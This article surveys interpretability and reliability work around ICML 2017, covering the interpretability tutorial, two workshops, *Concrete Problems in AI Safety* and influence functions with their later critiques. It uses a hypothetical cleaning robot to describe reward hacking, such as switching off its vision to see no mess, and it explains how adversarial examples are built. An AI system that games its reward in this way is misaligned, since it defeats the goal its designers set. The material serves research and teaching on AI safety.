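# Reliability and interpretability at ICML 2017 in Sydney

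## The conference and the safety problems of the year before

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly research meeting on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs derive their behaviour from data instead of rules a programmer writes. It first met in Pittsburgh in 1980. The 34th meeting ran from 6 to 11 August 2017 at the convention centre on Darling Harbour in Sydney. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company whose staff attended, put attendance at about 2,400. The chairs reported in the programme book of ICML (2017) that they had accepted 434 of 1,676 submissions, roughly one in four. Both figures were records. They also scheduled nine tutorials and 22 workshops.

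Some of these sessions dealt with whether people can understand what a trained program does and rely on it. Been Kim of Google Brain presented the tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which she co-authored with Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard. It was one of the sessions in the week's first slot, from 8:45 to 11:00 am on Sunday 6 August. Interpretability is how well someone can explain a model's behaviour in terms a person understands. According to the tutorial's abstract, the term's exact meaning was in dispute at the time.

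The paper sessions then ran from 7 to 9 August, in nine parallel tracks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), the prize-winning paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford, was in the session "Supervised learning 2" on Monday 7 August. It gave a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Workshops filled the last two days. The ICML workshop book (2017) lists the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) on Thursday 10 August and Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild on Friday 11 August, in neighbouring rooms.

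### How a model learns and how it can fail

The speakers assumed their audience knew a few terms, which can all be explained with one hospital example. Kim and Doshi-Velez's slides drew on a 1990s project whose researchers built models to predict a patient's probability of dying from pneumonia. The example here is a hypothetical hospital that builds such a model today.

The training data are the records of past patients, each with its outcome. The features are the facts in each record that the model uses, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero means a 50% risk. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

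To adjust them, the hospital needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p) for a patient who died and −ln(1 − p) for one who survived, where p is the model's predicted risk of death. If the model gave a patient who died an 80% risk, the loss is 0.22. If it gave the same patient a 10% risk, the loss is 2.30. Training reduces the average loss over all records.

It does so by following the gradient downhill. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. In this model the slope for a weight is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, and x is the value of the feature. The patient who died after a forecast of 10% was over 80, so a feature that equals 1 for anyone over 80 has a slope of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A larger weight on old age would therefore have lowered the loss, and a step of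 one tenth of the slope raises that weight by 0.09. The computer repeats these steps over all the records until the loss stops falling.

If a model has only ten weights, a doctor can read them to see why it rated a patient as it did. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and can have millions of parameters, which may mean nothing to a doctor. Such a network is called a black-box model because people can see its predictions but cannot easily tell the reasons for them.

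A low loss on past records also hides two kinds of failure. The first comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. For example, a hospital might train a model on working-age patients, and a geriatric ward might then adopt it. The second comes from adversarial examples. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, who presented work on them at another Sydney workshop, defined these as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural ones but that a network misclassifies.

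The arithmetic behind adversarial examples is simple for a linear model. Suppose the hospital's model reads a chest X-ray of 200 by 200 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.0125, positive or negative, on each pixel. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. No viewer would notice the change, but over 40,000 pixels it adds 40,000 × 0.0125 × 0.01 = 5 points to the score, enough to move a patient's predicted risk from 8% to 92%. For a neural network, the attacker again finds the direction from the gradient, this time the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed.

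### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A year before the Sydney conference, a group of researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had tried to turn worries about AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. Olah (2016) announced their paper on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

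Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective.

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, switches off its vision.

An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise the robot for the difference between the present state of the room and its initial state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would also resist changes that other people make, and even changes that would have happened anyway. A better baseline is the room as it would have been had the robot stood still, but standing still is not always passive, for example when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops moving.

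"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argued that reward hacking is a research topic because designers' mistakes in setting objectives have common causes. This answered the possible objection that each bad objective is one designer's mistake, for that designer to correct. One cause is that a cleaning robot sees only part of the office, so its reward has to rest on an imperfect measure of cleanliness. Another is that a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once it is rewarded. For example, bleach use may go along with cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

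The next problem arises when the designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often.

- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, yet it cannot ask the staff about every object.

The paper proposes a test case in which an agent sees its reward on only a random 10% of attempts and must still learn nearly as fast as one that sees it every time. The agent would have to find easily observed signs of the true reward, such as visible dirt, and learn when to trust them.

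In the remaining two problems the objective is right and the learning goes wrong.

- **Safe exploration:** the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Distribution shift gets the most mathematical treatment. The training data have distribution p₀, and the data in use have distribution p*. Amodei and colleagues asked for a model that often does well on p* and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or call for help. They added the second requirement because a model can be confident when it is wrong. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones.

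One standard remedy assumes that only the mix of inputs x changes, while the chance of each outcome y for a given input stays the same: p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). The designer can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose patients over 80 made up 10% of the hospital's records and make up 40% of admissions on the new ward. Each of their records then gets a weight of 4, and each younger patient's record gets a weight of 2/3. If only one training record in a thousand came from someone over 80, the weight would be 400 and the estimate would depend heavily on a handful of people. Amodei and colleagues thought the assumption itself was the more serious weakness. It means that an 85-year-old with given readings runs the same risk in both places. Nobody can test that without outcomes from the new ward, so if it is false, the model can fail without warning.

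Interpretability is not one of the paper's five problems. It appears near the end, under "transparency", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. The paper covers adversarial examples mostly under security, though the group noted that they could also fool a learned reward function. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was therefore close to the five problems, while the tutorial and WHI covered a topic that the paper had named but set aside. Neither workshop's description in the Sydney programme cites the paper, and the connection is through subject matter and people.

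*Concrete Problems* makes an argument and describes experiments for each problem, but leaves them for others to run. Some followed soon after Sydney. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), published that November, turned several of the problems into small test environments. After some tuning, two existing learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed where it differed from what the designer wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for noticing the difference, but it showed that researchers could produce the failure on demand. The list of problems has lasted, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain accident risk. It also cites a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that widens "safety" to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

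### The earlier workshops and their organisers

Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others and was already organising a workshop on the same subject. In *CfP*, a call for papers posted that April, Steinhardt (2016) invited work on how to be confident that a system that did well in the past will keep doing well when its inputs are new or hostile. The first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop took place in New York on 23 June 2016, the day after Olah's announcement. Steinhardt's co-organisers included Percy Liang, who later wrote with Koh on influence functions, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge.

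The second edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, took place in Barcelona in December 2016 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the other large machine-learning conference of the time. The themes of the New York call were robustness, adaptation to change, and monitoring by humans. The Barcelona description added awareness, meaning a system's ability to detect that conditions have changed or that its own confidence is miscalibrated. The organisers also asked what to do once systems run on a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible", a concern close to scalable oversight. Steinhardt, Weller, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli organised the Sydney edition.

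WHI had also started in New York in June 2016, so Sydney was its second edition. Kush Varshney, Weller, Kim and Dmitry Malioutov organised it and edited its ICML (2017) proceedings. In a speaker profile, *Been Kim*, Kim lists the tutorial, both editions of WHI and a NIPS 2016 workshop on interpretable models for complex systems. Kim opened the week with the tutorial and helped to run WHI on Thursday. Weller helped to run both WHI and Friday's reliability workshop. Koh gave an invited talk at WHI three days after presenting the influence-function paper.

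Because so few people held so many of the roles, agreement between the events is weak evidence that the wider field agreed. The interpretability workshop did continue, however. In *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, Weller, Xiang and colleagues announced a fifth edition for July 2020, with Kim and Varshney still among the organisers.

### Four kinds of evidence

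The speakers in Sydney supported their claims in very different ways. Kim and Doshi-Velez relied mainly on conceptual argument, which can show that researchers are using one word for several things but not that a given explanation helps anyone. Koh and Liang could check their computation. In the hospital example, they would estimate how a forecast would change if one old record were missing from the training data, then check the estimate by deleting the record, retraining the model and comparing the forecasts. Researchers at the workshops tested algorithms on data and, in one case, tested users. Such tests let them compare methods, but the results depend on the task they chose. Reports from running systems reflected the conditions that ultimately matter, but in those conditions it is usually hardest to tell what caused an improvement.

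## Arguments about what an explanation is and how to judge one

The tutorial opened with one of the pneumonia models from the 1990s, which contained the rule that a patient with asthma has a lower risk of dying. The rule held in the hospital records because doctors considered these patients high-risk and treated them aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that kept their death rate low. A low loss would not have revealed this problem, because the rule made predictions on past records more accurate. Kim and Doshi-Velez, who took the example from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, then asked what else the model had learned.

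One answer is to use only models that people can read. Kim tested this on the audience with decision trees, which sort a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path ended in an instruction, such as to clap or stomp, which people had to carry out as soon as they reached it. The trees grew from three questions to about twenty, and the audience had to follow the last one for a kangaroo on a sunny day at ICML 2017 in Australia. Kim then asked whether anyone could explain the tree's overall logic or guess which feature it would use most often. Rule lists had the same problem. One that began "if sunny and hot, go swim" grew to 13 lines, and a reader can apply the tenth line only after ruling out the nine before it.

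The slides give no scores for the exercise, so it doesn't show at what size a tree becomes unreadable, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that decision trees are always understandable. Lipton (2016) had made the same point at the first WHI in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, as part of a broader objection that the word "interpretability" has several meanings. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which is possible with 20 weights but not with a thousand. It can mean that each part makes sense by itself, or that there is a mathematical proof of how the training will behave. It can also refer to explanations after the fact, such as a list of similar past cases, which need not describe how the model reached its prediction. Kim's largest tree failed only in the first sense, since each question in it was still clear.

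### Knowing enough for the task

Most of the tutorial came from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which the two speakers had written earlier that year (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). They required only that an explanation make sense to a person, a definition broad enough to include most of what Lipton had separated. In their slides, they narrowed the definition by purpose, saying that nobody can understand every part of a large model for every input, so the aim is "knowing enough for your downstream tasks".

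What counts as enough depends on why a prediction alone will not do. Kim and Doshi-Velez's central claim was that people need explanations when a problem is underspecified, meaning that they cannot write down everything they want from the system. More data or a cleverer algorithm cannot close such a gap. They gave five cases:

- **Safety:** engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.
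- **Debugging:** a developer can see that a system goes wrong and needs to find out why.
- **Science:** a researcher wants to learn something new and cannot specify it in advance.
- **Mismatched objectives:** a clinical system might optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. A related case is a choice between antidepressants, where the patient has to decide which side effects to risk.
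- **Law and ethics:** the law may require an explanation, or a lender may want to avoid forms of discrimination that it has not thought of yet.

They distinguished underspecification from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. The asthma rule was a problem of underspecification. The hospital wanted to know how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient without special treatment, but its records showed how patients fared with it. More records from the same wards would only have increased the model's confidence that asthma was protective.

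Kim and Doshi-Velez also said that explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied a problem so well that they trust the system without one. Their paper's examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. In their slides, they added systems that people could game if they knew the rules. They thought explanations could also help with related concerns such as privacy, but that once researchers have a formal definition of privacy, they can test for it directly.

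This is a good argument that many machine-learning problems are missing something, but a weaker one that explanations supply it. People could catch the asthma rule because doctors already knew asthma was dangerous. If a model picked up an equally misleading pattern about a poorly understood disease, a doctor could read the rule and see nothing wrong with it.

### The methods and the profit quiz

Kim sorted existing methods by when people use them. Before building a model, people can plot the data or pick out informative examples. MMD-critic, a method Kim had developed with two colleagues, picks out "prototypes" that represent the data well and "criticisms" that the prototypes fail to represent. While building a model, people can restrict it to short rules, a few features, or comparisons with earlier cases ("it worked for other patients like you"). They can also require that the output only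 rise as a given feature rises.

People can explain a finished model by training a simpler one to mimic it, inspecting the inner layers of a network, or changing something and seeing how the prediction changes. The last approach is called sensitivity analysis, and Kim's examples included influence functions, which apply it to the training data. The audience answered multiple-choice questions on the limits of each method. For instance, the simpler model may work differently from the one it mimics, and explanations of two similar cases may contradict each other.

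A quiz adapted from work by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues showed a subtler difficulty. A bookseller's profit is the product of three factors, each of which rises by one between 2016 and 2017, and participants had to decide how much of the increase in profit was due to each factor.

| Factor | 2016 | 2017 | Rise in profit if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of books bought | 4 | 5 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |
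| Price of a book | 1 | 2 | 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 |
| Currency rate | 3 | 4 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Profit | 12 | 40 | Sum: 19 |

Profit rose by 28, which leaves 9 unaccounted for. That 9 comes from factors changing together. The three pairs contribute 3, 4 and 1, and all three factors together contribute 1. Changing the factors one after another accounts for all 28, but the amount credited to each factor then depends on the order. The number of books is credited with 3 if it changes first and 8 if it changes last. The same problem arises whenever someone divides a prediction among features that interact, and arithmetic alone does not determine which division is right. Shapley values, which average over all the orders, are one convention for choosing.

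### Three levels of evaluation

Kim summed up the current practice for choosing between explanations as "You know it when you see it" and admitted to having made such claims too. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of test instead.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. Researchers might count doctors' diagnostic errors with and without an explanation. One of the paper's examples is a homework-hint system, which researchers can judge by students' later test scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to use human-written explanations as a baseline. These studies give the best evidence that an explanation is useful, but they take up experts' time, and their results are hard to compare across tasks.

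Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the job with a simplified task. A participant might see an explanation and a new input and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. These experiments cost less and can involve more people, but the simplified task may leave out whatever made the real one difficult. Asking participants only to pick the better of two explanations is a weaker test, because they may pick the more plausible one, and Lipton had warned that explanations designed to please people can be plausible and misleading.

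In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers choose a measurable stand-in for quality, such as the number of features a model uses, and try to improve it without running experiments with people. This needs few resources and suits the way machine-learning researchers already work, but the stand-in may be unrelated to what users need. One question in the slides is whether a model with five features would save more patients than one with ten. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate after human experiments had validated the measure, but they also accepted it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

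They wanted results at each of the three levels to guide work at the others. One idea was a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and scores in the cells for how well each method served each task. Patterns in the table might show which features of a task matter, such as how much time the user has or whether the question is about one decision or the whole model. Cheaper experiments could then test those guesses. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. More practically, they advised matching the test to the claim, so that anyone who says a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or on a closely related task.

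### Two challenges from the interpretability workshop

*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), presented at WHI four days after the tutorial, drops Doshi-Velez and Kim's assumption that explanations are for people. It measures interpretability relative to a "target model", which can be a person, a simple formula or any other predictor. If the target model has expected error e on a task, and information from a procedure changes that error to e′, the procedure is δ-interpretable when e′ ≤ δ × e, so a smaller δ is better.

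Dhurandhar and colleagues take their main example from an earlier study of health-insurance claims. A simple linear model with 32 groups of diagnoses predicted patients' future costs with an average error of 103.64% of mean spending. A complex model with 264 groups had an error of 96.52%. The study's researchers then added 19 of the finer groups to the simple model, which reduced its error to 95.83%, for a δ of 0.925 (95.83/103.64). Dhurandhar and colleagues also scored MMD-critic. A simple classifier using its 200 prototypes of handwritten digits had about a quarter of the error it had with 200 random digits (δ = 0.24).

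Researchers can calculate δ without recruiting participants, which makes it attractive. But the 19 extra variables improved the forecasts without showing how the complex model worked. The general version of the definition doesn't even require a complex model. It counts any information that improves performance as an explanation, so a better data set would qualify.

The definition also needs a correct measure of error, which an underspecified problem lacks. Adding the rule that asthma lowers risk to a simple pneumonia model would reduce its error on the hospital's records and so produce a good δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues' measure is therefore useful when the objective is sound, but it does not replace the tutorial's account of why people want explanations.

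In their most persuasive case, they gave an engineer at a semiconductor factory a list of at most four rules drawn from the records of 8,926 wafers. The engineer traced a fault to some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, but with one engineer and no comparison group, the case cannot show whether the fault would have been found without the rules.

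Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested that human satisfaction or confidence could serve as the measure where a task has no explicit one. Another WHI paper, Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), gives a reason to distrust that measure. It lists eight purposes of transparency and considers who receives the explanation and who benefits in each case. Six of them, such as debugging or letting someone contest a loan decision, are broadly good for society if the explanation is faithful. In the other two, a company explains a decision to keep customers comfortable or to get them to buy something. Weller cited a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. 60% of people let them when they gave no reason, 94% when they said "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when they said "because I have to make copies", which added no information. The favour was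 small, but the experiment shows that an explanation can persuade people without informing them.

Weller also argued that accurate information can make everyone worse off, using an example from road traffic known as Braess' paradox. Six drivers choose between two routes, each with a narrow road, where the delay is 10 times the number of cars, and a wide road, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. With three drivers on each route, every journey takes 10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 units of time. Then all the drivers learn of a link road, with a delay of 10 plus the number of cars, that lets them use both narrow roads. They settle with two drivers on each old route and two on the new one, where nobody can save time by switching. Each narrow road now carries four cars, and the journey takes 10 × 4 + 50 + 2 = 92 units on the old routes and 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 on the new one.

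The drivers learned about a road, not a model's reasoning, so the example shows only that harm is possible when people compete. It does add harm from honest use to the tutorial's list of exceptions, which had already mentioned gaming. Weller went further and argued that if a self-driving car passes thorough safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it might make sense to use it without fully understanding it, as people do with aircraft autopilots. Kim and Doshi-Velez would presumably agree once there was a long record of safe use. Until then, their objection is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to include.

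### How practice has followed

Researchers have adopted the terms for the three levels more readily than they have done the work the levels describe. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people, and only 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, included such a test. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text, but Suh and colleagues noted that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7%. The studies they found were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether an output was explainable.

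A count based on more than abstracts was higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% of the papers included user studies, 77% proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, though about three quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful. They propose validating automatic measures against people's performance on a particular task, which is close to the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim set in 2017.

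There has been more testing in medicine. Of the 82 papers in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 80 appeared in 2019 or later. But the results of user studies have not always favoured explanations. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the model's confidence. Explanations based on rules or examples, two of the forms in Kim's tutorial, often made people rely more on the model even when it was wrong.

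Judging explanations by eye has been even less reliable. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collected reports of methods that produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Some researchers who had hoped to understand networks completely have moved towards "knowing enough". Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed at a full account of how its models work. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Neel Nanda and colleagues described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team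 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). That team now measures its progress on tasks with testable results, which brings back the 2017 question of how well a stand-in task represents the real one.

These decisions about where to spend effort do not prove that complete explanations are impossible. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, large networks will be decomposable in Lipton's sense, like Kim's largest tree, but people will still need a way to follow how the parts work together.

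## Influence functions, checked by retraining the model

Koh and Liang asked which training examples led a model to a given prediction. They made the question precise by asking how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without a particular example. Their paper won the conference's Best Paper Award (ICML, 2017).

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it and retrain the model, which is called leave-one-out retraining. A hospital with 50,000 records would have to train 50,000 more models to do this for every patient. An influence function estimates the results of retraining using only the model the hospital already has. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. One of the studies Koh and Liang cite had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

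### From a small change in weight to a missing example

The average loss R(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, weights each of the n training examples by 1/n. Koh and Liang gave one example z a little extra weight ε and worked out how far the best parameters would move.

1. At the original minimum, the gradient of R is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so the old parameters are no longer quite the best.
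2. If the parameters move by Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. It describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction.
3. The new minimum is where the two slopes cancel, HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss as a quadratic with curvature H and moves to its minimum. The parameters change by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of extra weight on z. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that loss, −∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). Since z has a weight of 1/n, removing it means setting the extra weight ε to −1/n.

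An example therefore has a large influence if the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient large, or if few other examples constrain the parameters. A single 85-year-old among thousands of younger patients could meet both conditions.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian H is 1. Removing 10 corresponds to ε = −1/5, so the predicted change in the mean is (1/5) × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature from the value 10. With thousands of examples, that error would be tiny.

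The second step can produce a larger error. For a test value of 3, the loss starts at ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the predicted change is again −1.2. That would make the loss −0.7, but a squared error cannot be negative. The real loss falls to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The estimate extends the slope at θ = 4 in a straight line, whereas the real loss reaches its lowest point at θ = 3 and then rises, so influence functions are reliable only when the model changes little.

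### Avoiding the inverse of the Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang's first test model had n = 55,000 and p = 7,840, or about 3.9 trillion operations. They avoided this computation because they needed only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the test example. They could then combine that vector with the gradient of each training example.

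They started from Hessian-vector products. For any vector v, Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and a computer can find it in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient. The method of conjugate gradients then uses only these products to find H⁻¹v, which is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. An exact answer can take p rounds, each using all the training data, but fewer rounds usually give a good approximation.

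Random sampling is faster on large data sets. It uses the fact that, for a number h between 0 and 1, 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … If h is 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The same series gives the inverse of a suitably scaled Hessian, and each new term takes one Hessian-vector product. Koh and Liang estimated each product from a single randomly chosen training example. With t terms and r repetitions to average out the noise, the method takes on the order of np + rtp operations. They used r = 10 and t = 5,000, which reduces the number of operations from 3.9 trillion to about 820 million.

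### What retraining showed

The first check used logistic regression, the kind of weighted-sum model in the hospital example, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed these images one at a time, retrained the model after each removal and measured the change in loss on the test image. The predicted changes closely matched the measured ones, and estimates computed by random sampling were also accurate.

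Logistic regression satisfies the assumptions behind the formula because its loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and training can reach the minimum. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. To test the formula in that case, Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST images. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps. They added a damping term, a small constant that makes the curvature positive in every direction, and tested the 100 most influential images. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

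To save time, Koh and Liang continued training this network for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of retraining it from scratch. Basu, Pope and Feizi later compared the two procedures and got similar correlations in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). A more important limit is that Koh and Liang tested only one very small network, and only on the images with the largest predicted effects.

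A third check used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the derivatives in the formula do not exist. The raw estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

All three checks are functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, since no people took part. They are unusually strong for that category because retraining measures the quantity the method is supposed to estimate, but they do not show that a list of influential examples helps anyone.

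### Comparing models and finding bad data

Koh and Liang then tried the method on practical problems. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. One was Inception, a large pre-trained network, and they retrained only its top layer. The other was a support vector machine that compared images by their pixels. Both correctly classified the same picture of a fish, but for different reasons. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the picture's, and similar fish mostly helped while dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, pixel differences mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded that Inception had picked up the distinctive look of clownfish, but they based this on their own reading of a few images.

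In the hospital experiment, Koh and Liang knew the cause of the model's errors because they had created it. The model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted, using data on 20,000 of them. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences on one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth pushed it the right way.

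In the last experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They then simulated a person who checks emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss and corrects any wrong label. This repaired the data after fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels, but real labelling mistakes may follow patterns that random flips do not. They also showed that someone who can make small changes to training data can cause errors on chosen test images.

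Koh and Liang posted a revision in December 2020 that left the main results unchanged. They gave Frank Hampel and Louis Jaeckel more credit for the technique's origins, fixed typos and made a few descriptions more specific. For example, they changed "some of the most helpful training images were dogs" to say that the fifth most helpful image was a dog. They did not respond in the revision to the criticism that Basu and colleagues had published that June.

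### The dispute over deep networks

Basu and colleagues repeated the comparison with retraining, using larger networks. They trained all these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The table gives their correlations for the 40 most influential training images, using the test image with the highest loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
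|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

They confirmed Koh and Liang's result for the small network, but without weight decay the correlation on MNIST fell from 0.95 to 0.41. It also fell sharply for training images with less extreme influence scores. Larger networks generally had lower correlations. Each figure in the table comes from a single test image.

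On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard for checking the estimates here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing a single training image, so the low correlations do not show how much of the error came from the influence estimates.

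Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the damped estimate in a neural network approximates the effect of starting from the finished model, rather than retraining, and raising its loss on one example while penalising changes to its parameters and to its outputs on the training data. They called this the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence that measures the change in outputs.

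This matters in the five-number example if training stops early, at θ = 5 instead of 4. Removing the 10 and training to the end gives θ = 2.5, a change of −2.5, but −1 of that comes from finishing the training. The influence estimate is (1/5) × (5 − 10) = −1, which is close to Bae and colleagues' target of −1.25, calculated with no penalty on the parameters, and far from the −2.5 given by full retraining.

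Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted this target in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, for language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Retraining models of that size once for each example would be impractical, so they checked their approximations against this target instead. This made the method usable on large models, but agreement with the target does not show what would happen if a developer deleted the example and retrained the model.

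### Following the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to retraining as the standard. Their method drops the assumption that training has reached a minimum. It works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how a slight change in each example's weight would have affected the final loss. They also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that a retrained model would differ only because of the missing examples.

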